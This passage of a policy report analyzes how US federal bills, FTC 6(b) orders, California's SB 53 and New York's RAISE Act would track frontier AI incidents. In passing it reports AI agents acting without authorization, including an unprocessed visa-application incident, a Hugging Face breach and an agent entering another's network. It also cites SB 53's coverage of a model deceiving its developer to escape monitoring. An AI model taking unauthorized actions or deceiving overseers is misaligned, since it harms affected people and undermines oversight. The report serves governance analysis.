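On September 24, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a bill that would give the FTC clearer authority (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC would enforce "disclosure requirements for certain AI companies".

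A law like this would remove the advantage that Section 5 gives developers that say nothing about safety. Saying nothing would itself be a violation, and the FTC would not have to prove that it injured consumers.

When Congress asks the FTC to enforce a new law, it often treats a violation as if the company had broken a trade regulation rule. It did this for children's privacy and for online subscriptions. If the senators' bill follows the same pattern, a developer that knowingly withheld a disclosure for 90 days could owe:

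90 days × $53,088 = $4,777,920

The daily amount is about 76 times the fine for ignoring a 6(b) order. A frontier developer could still afford it, but a court could also order the company to make the disclosure.

To help with tracking, the bill would need to cover developers' internal use of models as well as models on sale, because developers were still testing the systems behind the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach. It would also need a confidential channel to the FTC, because a developer cannot safely publish a full account of how somebody got around its security.

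Developers might challenge the law under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report how much computing power a training run used, or when an agent entered someone else's network, should be safer because those are facts. Developers would have a much stronger case against having to explain whether a model is politically biased.

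Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it expires, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Bills that would require safety reviews

Other members of Congress want the government to test models as well as collect information about them. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a mandatory Energy Department testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed a model without participating would owe at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that a year later, after the summer's breaches, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation.

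Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government stop unsafe releases, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

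None of these proposals had become law by early December. The most important objection came from the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, on the day of the Joint Commitment, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Eastland adds that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but lawsuits come after the harm, and there are few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent acts on its own. Liability also cannot replace tracking, because a victim can sue only over an incident that somebody has discovered.

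The attempt to override state laws was another obstacle, since safety advocates did not want to trade them for weaker federal ones. The three main frontier AI bills on the table in December all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
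| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organizations | Require approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |

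All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Even the MONITOR Act, a full licensing bill, would not give the job to the FTC. This division makes sense, because Commerce already has a group that tests frontier models, while the FTC has more experience catching companies that make false statements. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

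### California and New York already require reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The main duties in both laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

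| | White House demand | SB 53 | RAISE Act | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | All AI companies | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Companies that the FTC names |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | Any reasonable deadline that the FTC sets |
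| Who receives the report | The task force | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's financial regulator | The FTC |
| Maximum fine | None stated | $1 million per violation for a large developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $698 a day, beginning 30 days after a notice of default |

The state laws have an important advantage over a 6(b) order because they apply automatically. A start-up that crosses the thresholds has to comply even if no official has heard of it. New York's registration should also give the state a current list of the largest developers, which the federal government does not have.

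SB 53 also requires other information that a tracker would want. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. California therefore already receives some of what the FTC would have to seek through quarterly 6(b) reports. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers that a company's own reports may leave out.

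But the states will hear about far fewer incidents than the White House wants to. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by its results, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Twenty unprocessed visa applications fall far short of either standard. The Hugging Face breach may not have qualified either, since nobody appears to have been hurt. Officials need reports of such near misses to spot a dangerous trend.

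The FTC could fill that gap by using a 6(b) order to ask companies about every unauthorized action by a model, whether or not it hurt anyone. It could also ask how much computing power each run used and who has access to the model's weights, neither of which the states routinely collect. Under current law, it would probably be best for the states to find the companies and the FTC to ask them the detailed questions.

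Much depends on what the states do with the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly plans for wildfires and earthquakes and may not have people who can assess a frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices as it implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### An FTC that answers to the President

The FTC is no longer politically independent, so the federal government could not put tracking in independent hands by giving it to the agency. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, requires agencies like the FTC to send major draft rules to the White House for review. It lets the White House budget office adjust how they spend their money. It also forbids their staff to argue, even in court, for a reading of the law that the President or the Attorney General rejects. If the President decided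 that the law did not let the FTC regulate training runs, the agency's lawyers would have to accept that.

A month later Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. In 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled that a president could not fire an FTC commissioner over policy differences, as President Roosevelt had done to William Humphrey. The Court ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

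Supporters of presidential control say it makes the agency accountable, because voters cannot remove an FTC commissioner but can vote out a President whose FTC ignored a warning about a dangerous model. Control also makes coordination easier. A tracker's most urgent findings would concern hacking or weapons, and Ferguson now works alongside the officials responsible for intelligence and defense. An independent chairman could have refused to join the task force, or spent the FTC's time on other work.

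The accountability argument is weaker for tracking than for most of the FTC's work. Voters judge a President on many issues at once. They would know very little about this one because the law keeps most of the reports secret, so they could not punish a President for neglecting a warning they never heard about.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Tracking would give the government information about which company was training the largest model and what had gone wrong in its tests, which a President could use to help a friendly company or embarrass a critic. The FTC's confidentiality rules would still apply, but the Justice Department, which the President also controls, would decide whether to prosecute a leak. Courts have already found that the FTC probably retaliated against Media Matters and two medical groups. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman,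 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing tied its warning about government scrutiny to the company's statements on AI policy. A company that expects to be punished for its views will give the government as little information as it legally can.

The FTC has also lost an internal check. When it had members from both parties, a commissioner who thought a case was weak could publish a dissent, as Ferguson did over Rytr. The law does not require the President to appoint anyone from the other party. Recent votes have been 2–0, and nobody from the other party now sees the confidential files.

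Congress can't restore the old protection for commissioners without a new Supreme Court ruling, but it could limit the damage from losing it. It could write the questions and the computing threshold into the statute, send incident reports to an agency with no power to punish, and give both parties' leaders on the relevant committees access to the results. A President could still tell the FTC not to enforce such a law, but officials would no longer choose which companies had to report.
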